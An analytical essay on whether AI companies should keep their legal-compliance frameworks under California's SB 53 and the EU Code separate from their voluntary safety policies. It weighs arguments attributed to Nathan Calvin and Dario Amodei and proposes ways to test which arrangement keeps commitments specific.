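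A company can write one document to cover both legal compliance and its own risk policy. METR (2025) published an example that draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's Code and, to a lesser extent, on companies' voluntary policies, but cautions that it may not fully satisfy the Code. A legal guide in The National Law Review recommends that companies treat the framework required by SB 53 as a "living governance document rather than a static compliance filing".

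If a company uses one document for both legal compliance and its own risk policy, every promise in it has legal force in California, but the company's lawyers have a reason to weaken all of them. A framework as loosely worded as xAI's would give the state little to enforce. With two documents, a company could be specific in at least one. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments. Neither arrangement would prevent that, though a company with a single document would have to publish its reasons.

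### What separation protects

Critics suspect that separating legal compliance from company policy lets firms keep regulators from enforcing their stricter promises. Nathan Calvin called Anthropic's compliance document a weaker alternative to the company's own policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei replied that both the document and the rewritten policy were necessary for flexibility.

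Whether separation benefits the public depends on what a company would have promised in a single document. Suppose a company is willing to make 40 promises in a voluntary policy, but its lawyers will allow only 20 of them in a compliance document. If a single document would have contained only 20, separation adds 20 voluntary promises and the law still covers as many as before. If it would have contained 35, separation adds five promises, but 15 that the law would have covered become voluntary.

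For promises that were already public, Calvin's side has the better argument. OpenAI had promised safeguards during development for "Critical" models a year before it wrote its compliance document. If it had used a single legal framework, it could have left that promise out only by deleting it publicly, and many people would have objected. With two documents, OpenAI could leave the promise where it was and write a looser version for regulators.

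Amodei's argument is stronger for new and experimental promises. Anthropic introduced the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap after separating its documents, and wants them to be ambitious enough that it may miss some. If missing a goal could have led to a fine, lawyers would probably have insisted on easier ones. Separation does less to protect candid admissions. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, so the attorney general or someone suing the company can quote an embarrassing passage whatever the reports' legal status.

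Anthropic's lobbying is mixed evidence of whether it wants to escape regulation. In June it called for governments to have the power to block its releases, which a company that wanted only to escape regulation would be unlikely to do. But Calvin also criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which he said would have overridden much state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems.

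If companies use their own policies to try out new promises, the ones that work should move into the compliance documents once they become routine. Anthropic has run its biological classifiers since May 2025, so a specific, binding commitment to keep them would be some evidence of this. If promises move only from the compliance documents into companies' own policies, or stay voluntary for years, Calvin's suspicion becomes more plausible.

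Researchers could also assess the latest frameworks against the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used in 2025. If companies with one document had become vaguer since SB 53 took effect, while Anthropic and OpenAI had stayed specific in their own policies, this would suggest that keeping separate documents preserves promises that lawyers would otherwise remove. The comparison would be weak because there are so few companies, and Anthropic's rewrite in February would complicate it. The EU's AI Office could make a more direct comparison, since it can request OpenAI's full framework, of which the public document is only a summary, and check whether the company is as frank there as in its voluntary publications.

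The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Amodei announced in a blog post on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. In the same post, he recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might extend its own period over time. Anyone with access to the company's records could easily check whether it had followed the rule. If the rule remains only in a blog post, Anthropic can drop it without a board vote. If Anthropic added it to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board would have to approve any change. Adding it to the compliance document would let California penalize the company for not waiting the full 14 days.
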